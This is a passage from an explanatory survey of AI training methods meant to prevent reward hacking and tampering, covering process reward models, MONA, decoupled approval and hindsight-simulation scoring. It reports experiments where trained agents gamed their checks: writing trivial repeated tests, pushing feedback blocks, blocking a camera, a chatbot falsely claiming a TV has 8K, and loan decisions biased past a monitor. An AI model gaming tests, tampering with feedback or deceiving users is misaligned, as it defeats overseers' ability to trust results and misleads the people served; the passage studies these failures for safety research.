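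The researchers trained two reward models, which predict how an overseer would score a piece of work. After each step, the outcome reward model predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, and the process reward model predicts whether all the steps so far are correct. A program produced the outcome labels by checking answers. For the process labels, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each.

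The solver wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. In some runs, a reward model had also chosen which solutions, or which individual steps, the solver was trained to imitate.

| How the solver learned | What picked the solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions that had the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
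| From solutions written by people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own solutions that had the right answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From solutions written by people | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From solutions written by people | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| From people, then from solutions the outcome model chose | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
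| From people, then from steps the process model chose | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only right answers led to nearly as few wrong answers as imitating full human solutions, and required people to supply only a number for each problem. But it led to more bad reasoning behind the right answers. The reasoning figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

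The outcome reward model removed almost as much bad reasoning as the process reward model. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

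### Competition problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder set of competition problems called MATH. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had wrong answers that the current process reward model had rated highly, which made each label useful for training it. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

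The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of those probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, and if one of them falls to 30%, the score falls to 0.25. The highest-scoring solution was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

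The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on answer labels at every size of training set. Models trained on a third kind of label, which marked only whether the whole solution was sound, performed between the two. So answer checking has two weaknesses: it gives credit to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and it doesn't show where a bad solution went wrong.

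The amount of step feedback helps explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Lightman and colleagues found that a little step feedback gives results similar to a lot of answer feedback, which fits the tie in the earlier study, but that step feedback gives better results as labels accumulate. Their labellers had covered almost fifty times as many solutions as those in the earlier study. The problems were also harder, and when most solutions contain a mistake, learning that another one is wrong gives little information.

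OpenAI's experiment was narrower than its announcement suggested. OpenAI trained only the judge, and never used the judge's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment therefore could not show how a solver responds to being rewarded for each step, or whether it learns to write steps that merely look right. Yet OpenAI announced that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and claimed as a safety benefit that this trains the model to reason in ways people endorse.

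The labellers also had information that overseers often lack. They saw a full reference solution in the GSM8K study and the correct answer in the MATH study. The solver didn't have this information, whereas the hard cases for overseer-belief scoring are those where the AI knows more than the overseer.

### Step labels made by finishing the solution

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to make them automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, a model called the completer starts from the step and finishes the solution several times, usually eight. The soft label is the fraction of these attempts that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any attempt does and 0 otherwise. Three steps might come out like this:

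| Step | Attempts that reach the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and routine | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wrong, but the completer sometimes repairs it | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Correct, but the completer cannot build on it | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong step gets a hard label of 1 and the clever one gets 0. Both errors are likely with eight attempts. If the completer recovers from a mistake one time in four, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. If it succeeds from a clever step only one time in twenty, that step gets a hard label of 0 about two times in three.

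Nobody has judged any of these steps. The soft label is an estimate of

Σ μ(y | a) · V(y),

where μ(y | a) is the probability that the completer reaches answer y after step a, and V(y) is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. This is outcome scoring averaged over several simulated endings. On the scale that Farquhar and colleagues drew up for MONA, it corresponds to an overseer who plays out the rest of the task in a simulator before grading. As the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts it, the estimate "remains anchored to the final target". A later method, PRIME, skips the repeated attempts and derives step rewards directly from answer labels.

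The labels would therefore reward tampering wherever the outcome record does. In the truck example, once the AI has turned the inspection camera away, every crossing is recorded as safe. Finishing the task many times from that point would give the step of turning the camera a perfect label.

In maths, such labels do improve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used them to train a small model, Mistral-7B, its score on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when it was trained with an outcome reward model. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the grader can tell good steps from bad.

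Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained graders on labels from three sources. They tested each grader separately on picking the best of eight solutions and on finding the first wrong step in a solution.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Right answers when picking from eight | Score for finding the first wrong step |
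|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the solution many times | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three graders rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The one trained on people's labels, despite having the fewest, was the best at judging steps and the worst at picking answers, although the differences in picking were small and a plain majority vote beat all three at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that solvers often reach right answers by flawed reasoning, and a grader that tolerates the flaws gets credit for choosing those solutions. They also found that many existing process reward models gave their lowest score to the last step, the one with the answer, which suggests that the models had drifted toward grading outcomes. These findings make the OpenAI result weaker evidence of how well its reward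 models judge steps, because Lightman and colleagues compared the models by how often they picked right answers.

### DeepSeek-R1 goes back to answers

By 2025, one of the best-known reasoning models had been trained without step grades. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose reward came from fixed rules. A program compared the model's mathematical answers with the correct ones and ran its code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the quality of the reasoning.

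R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training scored each solution relative to the others. Suppose four are right and get a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong and get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a training signal of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Every step in a right solution gets the same +1.7, even if the step is bad. Even so, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor.

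DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
- A solver trained against a learned grader finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates everything else.

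The last reason applies to learned graders of answers too, and DeepSeek avoided learned graders of both steps and answers for reasoning tasks. It did use learned graders to make the final R1 model helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek cautions that its experience doesn't prove step grading can't work. It also found process reward models useful for picking the best of several finished solutions, the use that the OpenAI study had tested.

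Grading answers alone left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to follow, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. This is a small example of outcome scoring conflicting with legibility, which matters to an overseer who hopes to supervise by reading the reasoning.

DeepSeek also left the reasoning unconstrained out of concern that human patterns of thought might limit what the model could discover. AlphaGo's move 37 raised the same concern, and the competition results suggest that it also applies to mathematics to some extent.

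### Whole proofs and proof checkers

Checking final answers doesn't help when the task is to prove something, because the proof itself is the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) brought back a learned grader for such tasks, a verifier model that reads the whole proof and looks for problems. The solver gets a higher reward for better proofs and for fixing its own mistakes before submitting. To stop the verifier from inventing problems, the developers added a check on whether the problems it reports are real. As the solver improves, they use more computing power for verification, which lets them label harder proofs without people.

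A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows the rules. It removes most of the need for judgment, because the overseer can reward acceptance and ignore how the proof looks. In the earlier notation, the observed outcome y then matches the true one almost exactly, and clever wording can't get a false proof accepted. The two outcomes can still differ if the checker has a bug or, more often, if the formal statement doesn't match the theorem that people wanted.

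AI has since solved famous open problems, including proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A finished proof doesn't show how developers trained the system that found it, so these successes are not a controlled test of outcome scoring. But they fit Ngo's point about AlphaGo, that an overseer can recognise a success without knowing which steps lead to it.

Some researchers want this kind of certainty for single steps in other kinds of work. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders are opaque and open to gaming, problems that checkable answers had removed. It replaces them with automatic checks of each step's output against a specification. If a step should return a list of dates, for instance, a program can confirm that it did. This check is exact, but a step can pass it with the wrong dates.

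### Whether learning needs step labels at all

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether step feedback contains information that a learner could not recover from totals. Suppose each solution has two steps, and the overseer reports only the total score:

| | Then B | Then B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Start with A | 2 | 1 |
| Start with A′ | 1 | 0 |

The totals show that A is worth one point more than A′, and B one point more than B′. In general, a learner can look for the step scores that best fit the totals and then proceed as if someone had graded every step. If J is a policy's true average score and Ĵ its average under the fitted step scores, the theorem says that, up to a constant factor and with probability at least 1 − δ,

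|Ĵ − J| ≤ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions and N is the number of scoring rules under consideration, one of which must be correct. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old data contain it.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. Suppose the data come from random choices between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the better option. The new policy's sequence of 20 choices is about a million times rarer in the data than under the new policy, but each single choice is only twice as rare. If what matters at each step doesn't depend on the path so far, C is 2 and the totals are enough. The extra data needed without step labels then grows at most as a power of the number of steps. By this bound, solutions twice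 as long could need eight times as much data. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage researchers have seen from step feedback is probably due to weak algorithms.

That conclusion is less certain for language models. When a model writes a solution, its situation includes everything it has written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation, and C goes back up to a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing another training method, but it seems to apply equally to step-by-step reasoning. Their theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas most reasoning models learn from solutions they write during training.

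A step that barely changes the chance of success is also hard to judge from outcomes. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that, without step labels, a learner can detect a bad step only by its effect on outcomes. By a standard statistical calculation, reliably detecting a mistake that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 25% takes about 55 solutions with the mistake and 55 without, while detecting one that cuts it from 50% to 49% takes about 40,000 of each.

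Jia and colleagues also find a fault in a common way of using automatic step labels. In a hypothetical two-step problem, the completer chooses at random. Route L leads to a choice between certain success and certain failure, so the completer succeeds half the time, but a better solver could always succeed. Route R leads to an 80% chance of success whatever the solver does next.

| | Label after step 1 | Label after step 2, played well | Sum of labels | Sum of improvements | True chance of success |
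|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route L | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Route R | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

A solver learns to take route R if it is rewarded with the labels themselves, which come from finishing the solution many times. Rewarding each step for how much it *improves* the completer's chance of success gives the right result. The completer starts with a 65% chance, so the improvements on route L are −0.15 and +0.5. The improvements along any route add up to the final chance of success minus the starting chance, and the starting chance is the same for every route.

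Jia and colleagues prove that this works for any completer. Such rewards have the same best policy as rewarding the final outcome, so they cannot remove a flaw in the outcome measure. If the best policy under outcome scoring includes turning the camera away, the best policy under step-by-step rewards does too.

### Steps that change something

No experiment on maths problems could have detected that flaw, because nothing a model writes changes the answer key. Uesato and colleagues recognised this. They argued that an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction may steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, and that rating each action separately removes the reward for doing so. One of their training methods comes close to myopic optimization, since it treats each step as a separate episode and keeps whichever of 96 candidates the process reward model scores highest.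 But the maths problems gave the model no users to influence and no record to alter, so the method had no such behaviour to prevent. OpenAI's experiments left its claim that process supervision is safer untested for the same reason.

Step rewards have since spread to agents that browse websites and operate computers, where actions do have effects. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding only the final outcome gives an agent too little information about which tools to choose. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes one way to set step rewards, which is to reward an agent for picking the same tool as a reference solution. This kind of matching can penalise an agent for a good action that differs from the reference solution's.

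Many developers work backwards from the result instead. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) wait until an agent has succeeded, tell the model how the episode ended, and measure how likely each action is given that ending. If three actions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so the first receives 1.5 times the normal credit and the others receive 0.75 times. Added to ordinary outcome rewards, this method raised a small model's success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% in a simulated online shop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on simulated household tasks. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) also grades an agent's steps only after the run is complete. These methods find the actions that led to a recorded success more efficiently, but if the agent achieved that success by falsifying the record, they would credit the falsification.

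*PRO-CUA* (2026) comes closer to scoring by the overseer's beliefs. Its grader, another model, is given the task, the actions so far and the proposed next action, and marks the proposal acceptable or not. The grader doesn't need an expert solution for comparison, and the agent can learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. The paper argues that a noisy grader does less harm in training than when its verdicts are used to choose actions, because one wrong verdict can decide an action but has little weight among thousands of training signals. That holds for random mistakes, but if the grader regularly approves the same kind of bad action, training pushes the agent toward it.

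## Experiments that reward approval instead of consequences

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested whether rewarding approval prevents tampering, which the maths experiments could not do. Their agents could alter their own feedback, choose the tests for their own work or block a camera.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents to collect apples in a simulated three-dimensional world. The feedback reached the training program through pairs of blocks in that world. The distance between the blocks in each pair represented a number, so an agent that pushed a block changed its own feedback. Agents trained in the ordinary way did this in 78% of episodes and collected hardly any apples.

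Replacing reward with myopically optimised approval helps, but an action that moves the blocks can still corrupt its own approval. *Decoupled approval* addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and trains only on the overseer's answer.

Suppose an agent works half the time and moves the blocks half the time. The overseer gives 1 point for working and 0 for moving the blocks, but whenever the agent moves the blocks, the training program receives a score that is 10 points too high.

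| What the feedback is about | Average for working | Average for moving the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

With separate draws, the blocks move equally often whether the question is about working or about moving them. The false 10 points therefore add 5 to both averages, and working keeps the 1-point lead that the overseer intended.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
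|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (the same two algorithms) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the benchmark because even an agent with nothing to gain sometimes disturbs the blocks. One version of decoupled approval matched it. The penalty failed because the agent found a way to move the blocks without triggering the detector.

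Most of the improvement came from myopic approval. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but they did not go looking for blocks. Decoupling then removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

The proof behind the method assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every action equally, so it does not cover an action that raises only its own rating, for example by persuading the overseer that such actions are good. Uesato and colleagues also assumed that the approval was accurate. In the experiment, it came from a network trained on the true rewards. A real overseer would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out.

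MONA drops the second action. Its overseer rates the action the agent takes, but must not use that action's observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues consider the earlier method similar in aim but think it depends on stronger assumptions.

### The three objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims at the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and myopic optimization at r₀ alone. MONA aims at

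r₀ + A,

where A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It takes the place of the later rewards. A purely myopic agent has no reason to prepare for anything, whereas a MONA agent prepares in the ways that its overseer expects to be useful.

In the truck example, the AI could turn the inspection camera away, losing 1 point, and then collect 10 points for crossing, whatever happened to the bridge. Ordinary training credits the first action with −1 + 10 = 9. MONA credits it with −1 plus the overseer's approval. The AI therefore learns to turn the camera away only if the overseer thinks that doing so improves the truck's prospects by more than 1 point, compared with leaving the camera alone. An overseer who sees no particular use in moving the camera therefore prevents the trick, even without suspecting it.

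This protection disappears if the overseer waits for the results. An overseer who sees a safe crossing in the records and credits the earlier step for it will set the approval at 10, and turning the camera away will score 9 again. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step labels made by finishing a task many times, as in Math-Shepherd. The overseer can still put great effort into a forecast or ask the AI to explain its action first, although an explanation gives the AI another way to win undeserved approval.

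With a good enough forecast, MONA loses no performance. If A is exactly the value of continuing in the best possible way, MONA finds the best policy. If A is the value of continuing as some expert would, MONA does at least as well as the expert and can do better, because at every step it compares all the available actions by how well the expert would do afterwards, and the expert's own choice is among them. However, both results measure performance by the environment's reward, which may itself be wrong.

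### What the agent has a reason to control

The theorem on incentives uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from each event to whatever it directly affects. The diagram also marks the agent's decision and the rewards that count toward it. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with one decision, a control incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to one of those rewards.

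For the camera trick, the path is:

turn the camera away → camera sees nothing → record shows a safe crossing → 10 points

Under ordinary training, the 10 points count toward the first decision. The agent therefore has a control incentive over everything on the path, and over every later situation and reward. MONA's diagram has the same arrows between situations, because the world works the same way. But under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count toward the first decision, and both depend on the situation right after the action. No path to either runs through a later situation, so the agent has no control incentive over anything later.

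The result depends on the diagram having no arrow from later situations back to the present approval. If the overseer waits for results before approving, the diagram needs that arrow, and the incentive returns. Even without the arrow, the agent still has a reason to control the present approval, for instance by making an action look better than it is.

The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so an AI that had somehow acquired long-term goals could still pursue a long hack. This was part of Ngo's objection to myopic training.

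### Writing tests for one's own code

Farquhar and colleagues first tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that wrote both programs and the tests for judging them. In its first turn, the model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. A fixed copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the problem. In its second turn, the model wrote a program and received a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

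This is a simple version of a likely future problem, in which developers have to rely on an AI to help define success. The researchers measured the programs' true quality with better tests that they kept out of training. They trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using identical rewards. The two methods differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests.

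Models given ordinary training earned more reward than the MONA models but did worse on the hidden tests. One problem was to write a program that sorts a list. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, one model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Later in ordinary training, models settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed answer.

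It is less obvious why the MONA models didn't write easy tests too. In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan pointed out that ten copies of a correct test are all correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give them full marks. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, replied that the grader probably slightly favored more thorough tests, despite its instructions. He also thought a grader that followed its instructions strictly would produce the same result, because nothing would push the model toward easy tests, but the team had not run that experiment.

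Lindner considers the mild preference realistic, since even a person who cannot judge tests well would find ten identical ones odd. The overseer therefore only needs to see the first step of a hack as slightly worse than honest work. If the two look equally good, the outcome depends on what the model already tends to do.

The researchers also had to design the experiment so that the hack would appear. They told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. In early versions of the task, the model hardly ever tried to cheat, and both methods produced legitimate programs. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can prevent this kind of hack, but not how often ordinary training would cause it.

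In a second task, ordinary training produced a model whose loan decisions depended on applicants' nationality, and a monitor meant to prevent this did not detect it. Training with MONA on the same rewards produced decisions that did not depend on nationality.

Another experiment with two AI bidders in a series of auctions was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

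### How far ahead the agent plans

The researchers used Camera Dropbox, a game on a four-by-four grid, to vary the planning horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count toward an action. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. For example, delivering one box in 10 steps earns 0.9 points, while blocking the camera and delivering both in 20 steps earns 1.8.

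For approval, the researchers used the value of carrying on with a policy that delivers one box and stops. They then added random noise to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. The agent's behaviour depended on both the horizon and the noise:

| | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate approval | Delivers one box | Delivers one box from most starting positions | Blocks the camera |
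| Noisy approval | Often fails the task | Mostly delivers one box | Blocks the camera |

With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the job properly. With noisy approval, it needed to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes, but looking too far ahead led it to the hack of blocking the camera with boxes. Lindner told Filan that a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 steps was safe and effective with noise. More noise narrowed this range by raising its lower end, since the agent had more mistakes to overcome while the hack took the same number of steps. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent could safely look further ahead.

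An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to accomplish anything, but it hacked less than one with very noisy approval. This fits the idea that the short horizon keeps the agent safe while approval makes it competent.

MONA could undo a hack that an agent had already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it. An agent that always blocked the camera learned under MONA to deliver a single box in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.

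Random noise is an easy test, though, because it favours the first step of a hack no more than any other step. Lindner thinks systematic errors could be more dangerous. A person who finds a certain kind of preparation impressive might reward it every time. The approval in this game also came from a policy that could already do the job properly, and a real overseer of a superhuman AI would not have such a policy.

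A longer horizon does not always bring higher rewards or more hacking. Suppose one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first route, which has the higher total. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. If it looks three steps ahead, it compares 91 with −91 and takes the first again. A myopic agent can similarly carry out a long hack by accident if the first step happens to look good for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore offer no general guarantee, but they think an agent is much less likely to find a hack by accident than by planning.

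### Forecasts that let the outcome back in

Some ways of producing approval seem careful but undo the protection. In the loan task, the model first wrote a summary of an application and then decided from the summary alone. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training did not change, and let the copy decide. They used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the model could not earn a reward by helping its own later decision, but it could earn one by influencing the frozen copy. The loan decisions again depended on nationality.

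This test falls in the middle of the scale of approval methods described earlier. In roughly falling order of safety, the methods leave these openings:

| How the overseer sets the approval | What training can still reward |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the job | Actions that only seem helpful for the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the AI finishes the job | Actions that look more useful than they are |
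| Delegates the prediction to a market or research team | Hacks that the forecasters foresee but don't report |
| Finishes the job personally, in a simulator or in reality | Hacks that the AI can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Has the AI finish the job in a simulator | Any hack that also works in the simulator |
| Watches the real episode to the end | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

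Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it for the test-writing experiment. The first method is safer but gives no approval to any plan the overseer could not carry out.

The prediction market is the least obvious danger. Suppose traders bet on whether a truck's crossing will be recorded as safe. Some realise that it will be if the camera faces away, so the price rises when the AI turns the camera. The overseer sees a favourable forecast and approves, without learning why the forecast is favourable. In the earlier notation, the traders have predicted the observed outcome y, but the overseer wanted to know the real outcome x.

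More generally, Filan concludes that trouble arises when an overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee the trick behind it. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company and giving it a profit target. The overseer can reasonably predict that the company will meet its target, but not that it will do so by fraud. An overseer who could not foresee the reward would give the action no special approval, and one who foresaw both the reward and the trick would object.

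Lindner agreed that such an overseer brings the outcome back into the score, and said he had no general way to prevent it. He thought this middle state of knowledge was less common than the other two. That may be true of one person thinking about a plan, but an overseer who forecasts better seems more likely to be in it. So better predictions from the overseer would make a MONA agent more capable, but may also make it less safe unless the overseer also understands the plans better.

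Other researchers show judges simulated outcomes to reduce single-step hacks such as sycophancy. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep judges relying on foresight and to address those hacks in other ways.

### A learned overseer

In the camera game, the approval came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could make. Heath (2026) tried replacing this calculation with a learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One simple model predicted how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, and another predicted how likely it was to be part of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

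| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results the original researchers had released. They confirm what the first experiment found, but they are not a new run of it. The third row comes from Heath's own training, and its zero is weak evidence of safety because the agent neither hacked nor did the job in about 88% of episodes. It may not have learned enough to do either.

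The limited training makes this likely. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. Heath acknowledges that longer training might produce a competent agent, or bring the hacking back.

The design also gives up part of MONA's appeal. MONA was supposed to work even when nobody can recognise a hack, but training a model to predict hacking requires someone to label examples of it. A better test would use an overseer that had learned only what useful work looks like, and would train the agent for as long as the original researchers did.

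### Costs and remaining hacks

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the test-writing task, models sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. The length penalty discouraged this because such programs are long.

Whether such hacks are easier to catch than longer ones depends on how much an AI can do in one step. A step might be one click or a whole day's work. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the AI could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. For example, someone might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Nobody knows how long a safe step would be for a strongly superhuman AI, but it might be very short.

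The other drawback is that rewarding approval can lose good plans that the overseer cannot follow, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the loss. When Lee Sedol returned to the board, he thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and the commentators began to see its point once they had studied it. Some of the opening moves that Go programs later introduced are better examples, because their value becomes clear only after another ten moves or so.

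To measure the loss, Filan proposed training a Go program on approval from a program that plays like a good amateur, and seeing how far the trained program surpasses its judge. Lindner liked the idea. He expects approval to be enough for substantially superhuman work in some fields, since he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he could not have thought of it himself.

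Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought people could still detect and correct most hacks in those systems before serious harm occurred, and recommended better monitoring first. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, which can teach an AI to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They would consider MONA sooner where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

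Sceptics think that the loss of capability from using MONA may bring little benefit even later. If developers can see the hacks, they can correct them one at a time and keep the full benefit of ordinary training. If they cannot see them, they have no evidence that MONA is preventing anything, and will find it hard to justify a less capable product. One sceptic doubted that invisible long-term hacks would be a problem in the AI systems that first greatly speed up safety research, and preferred to put the effort into other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible.

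A defender of MONA replied that developers can notice an improvement without noticing the hack. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding AI to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. The programs later fail, and everyone blames the difficulty of the work. If code from a MONA-trained AI fails less often, developers have a reason to switch even if they never learn why. They would need practice, because their first attempts at giving useful approval would probably go badly.

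Such a comparison would need realistic work and a record of later failures. Lindner said in 2025 that his team had hoped to demonstrate MONA on realistic tasks but had not managed to, partly because the language models of the time were poor at tasks with many steps.

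## Experiments that score after the outcome is known

MONA keeps the overseer from seeing what an action leads to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, Princeton University, 2025) recommends the opposite for chatbots that give advice. It argues that if people rate such a chatbot before they know how its advice turned out, training teaches it to mislead them.

Suppose a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot's notes list set A at $1,860 with 8K, set C at $1,438 with 8K, and set B at $1,010 with no resolution given. An honest chatbot recommends C. A chatbot that claims B has 8K makes the customer happier, because B looks like a bargain. If the customer rates the conversation straight away, the chatbot gets a higher score for the false claim, and any disappointment comes too late to affect the rating. In one of the study's conversations, a chatbot trained on immediate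 ratings made this claim, and the customer chose B.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let m be what the chatbot tells the customer, and d(m) what the customer then decides. As before, p stands for the person's probabilities, q for the AI's and V for the person's values. In simplified form, Liang and colleagues compare two quantities:

- the human's foresight value, Σ p(x | d(m), m) · V(x), which is how well the customer expects the decision to turn out after hearing m;
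- the AI-expected hindsight value, Σ q(x | d(m)) · V(x), which is how well it should turn out according to the AI's model of the world.

The message m appears twice in the foresight value, so the chatbot can raise that value by changing either what the customer buys or what the customer believes about the purchase. The hindsight value depends on m only through what the customer buys, so an empty promise does not raise it by itself.

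The hindsight value is a form of AI-belief scoring. To apply it, Liang and colleagues let the customer talk to the chatbot and make a decision. A world model, a language model used to predict events, then simulates the result, such as whether the television has 8K. The customer rates the chatbot only after this simulation. The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

Developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that nothing the chatbot said affects the prediction. This is why even an inaccurate world model can help. Suppose C has 8K and B lacks it, and the world model gets a set's resolution wrong 20% of the time. A purchase scores +1 if the set seems to have 8K and −1 if it doesn't. Recommending C then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and lying about B averages −0.6. Honesty still scores higher, though the errors narrow the gap from 2 points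 to 1.2.

This works for random errors. But if the world model regularly overrates one brand, training will teach the chatbot to steer customers toward that brand, even though the chatbot cannot create the error itself.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much hindsight a judge needs. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, the difference in value between two policies over those steps is within

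γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

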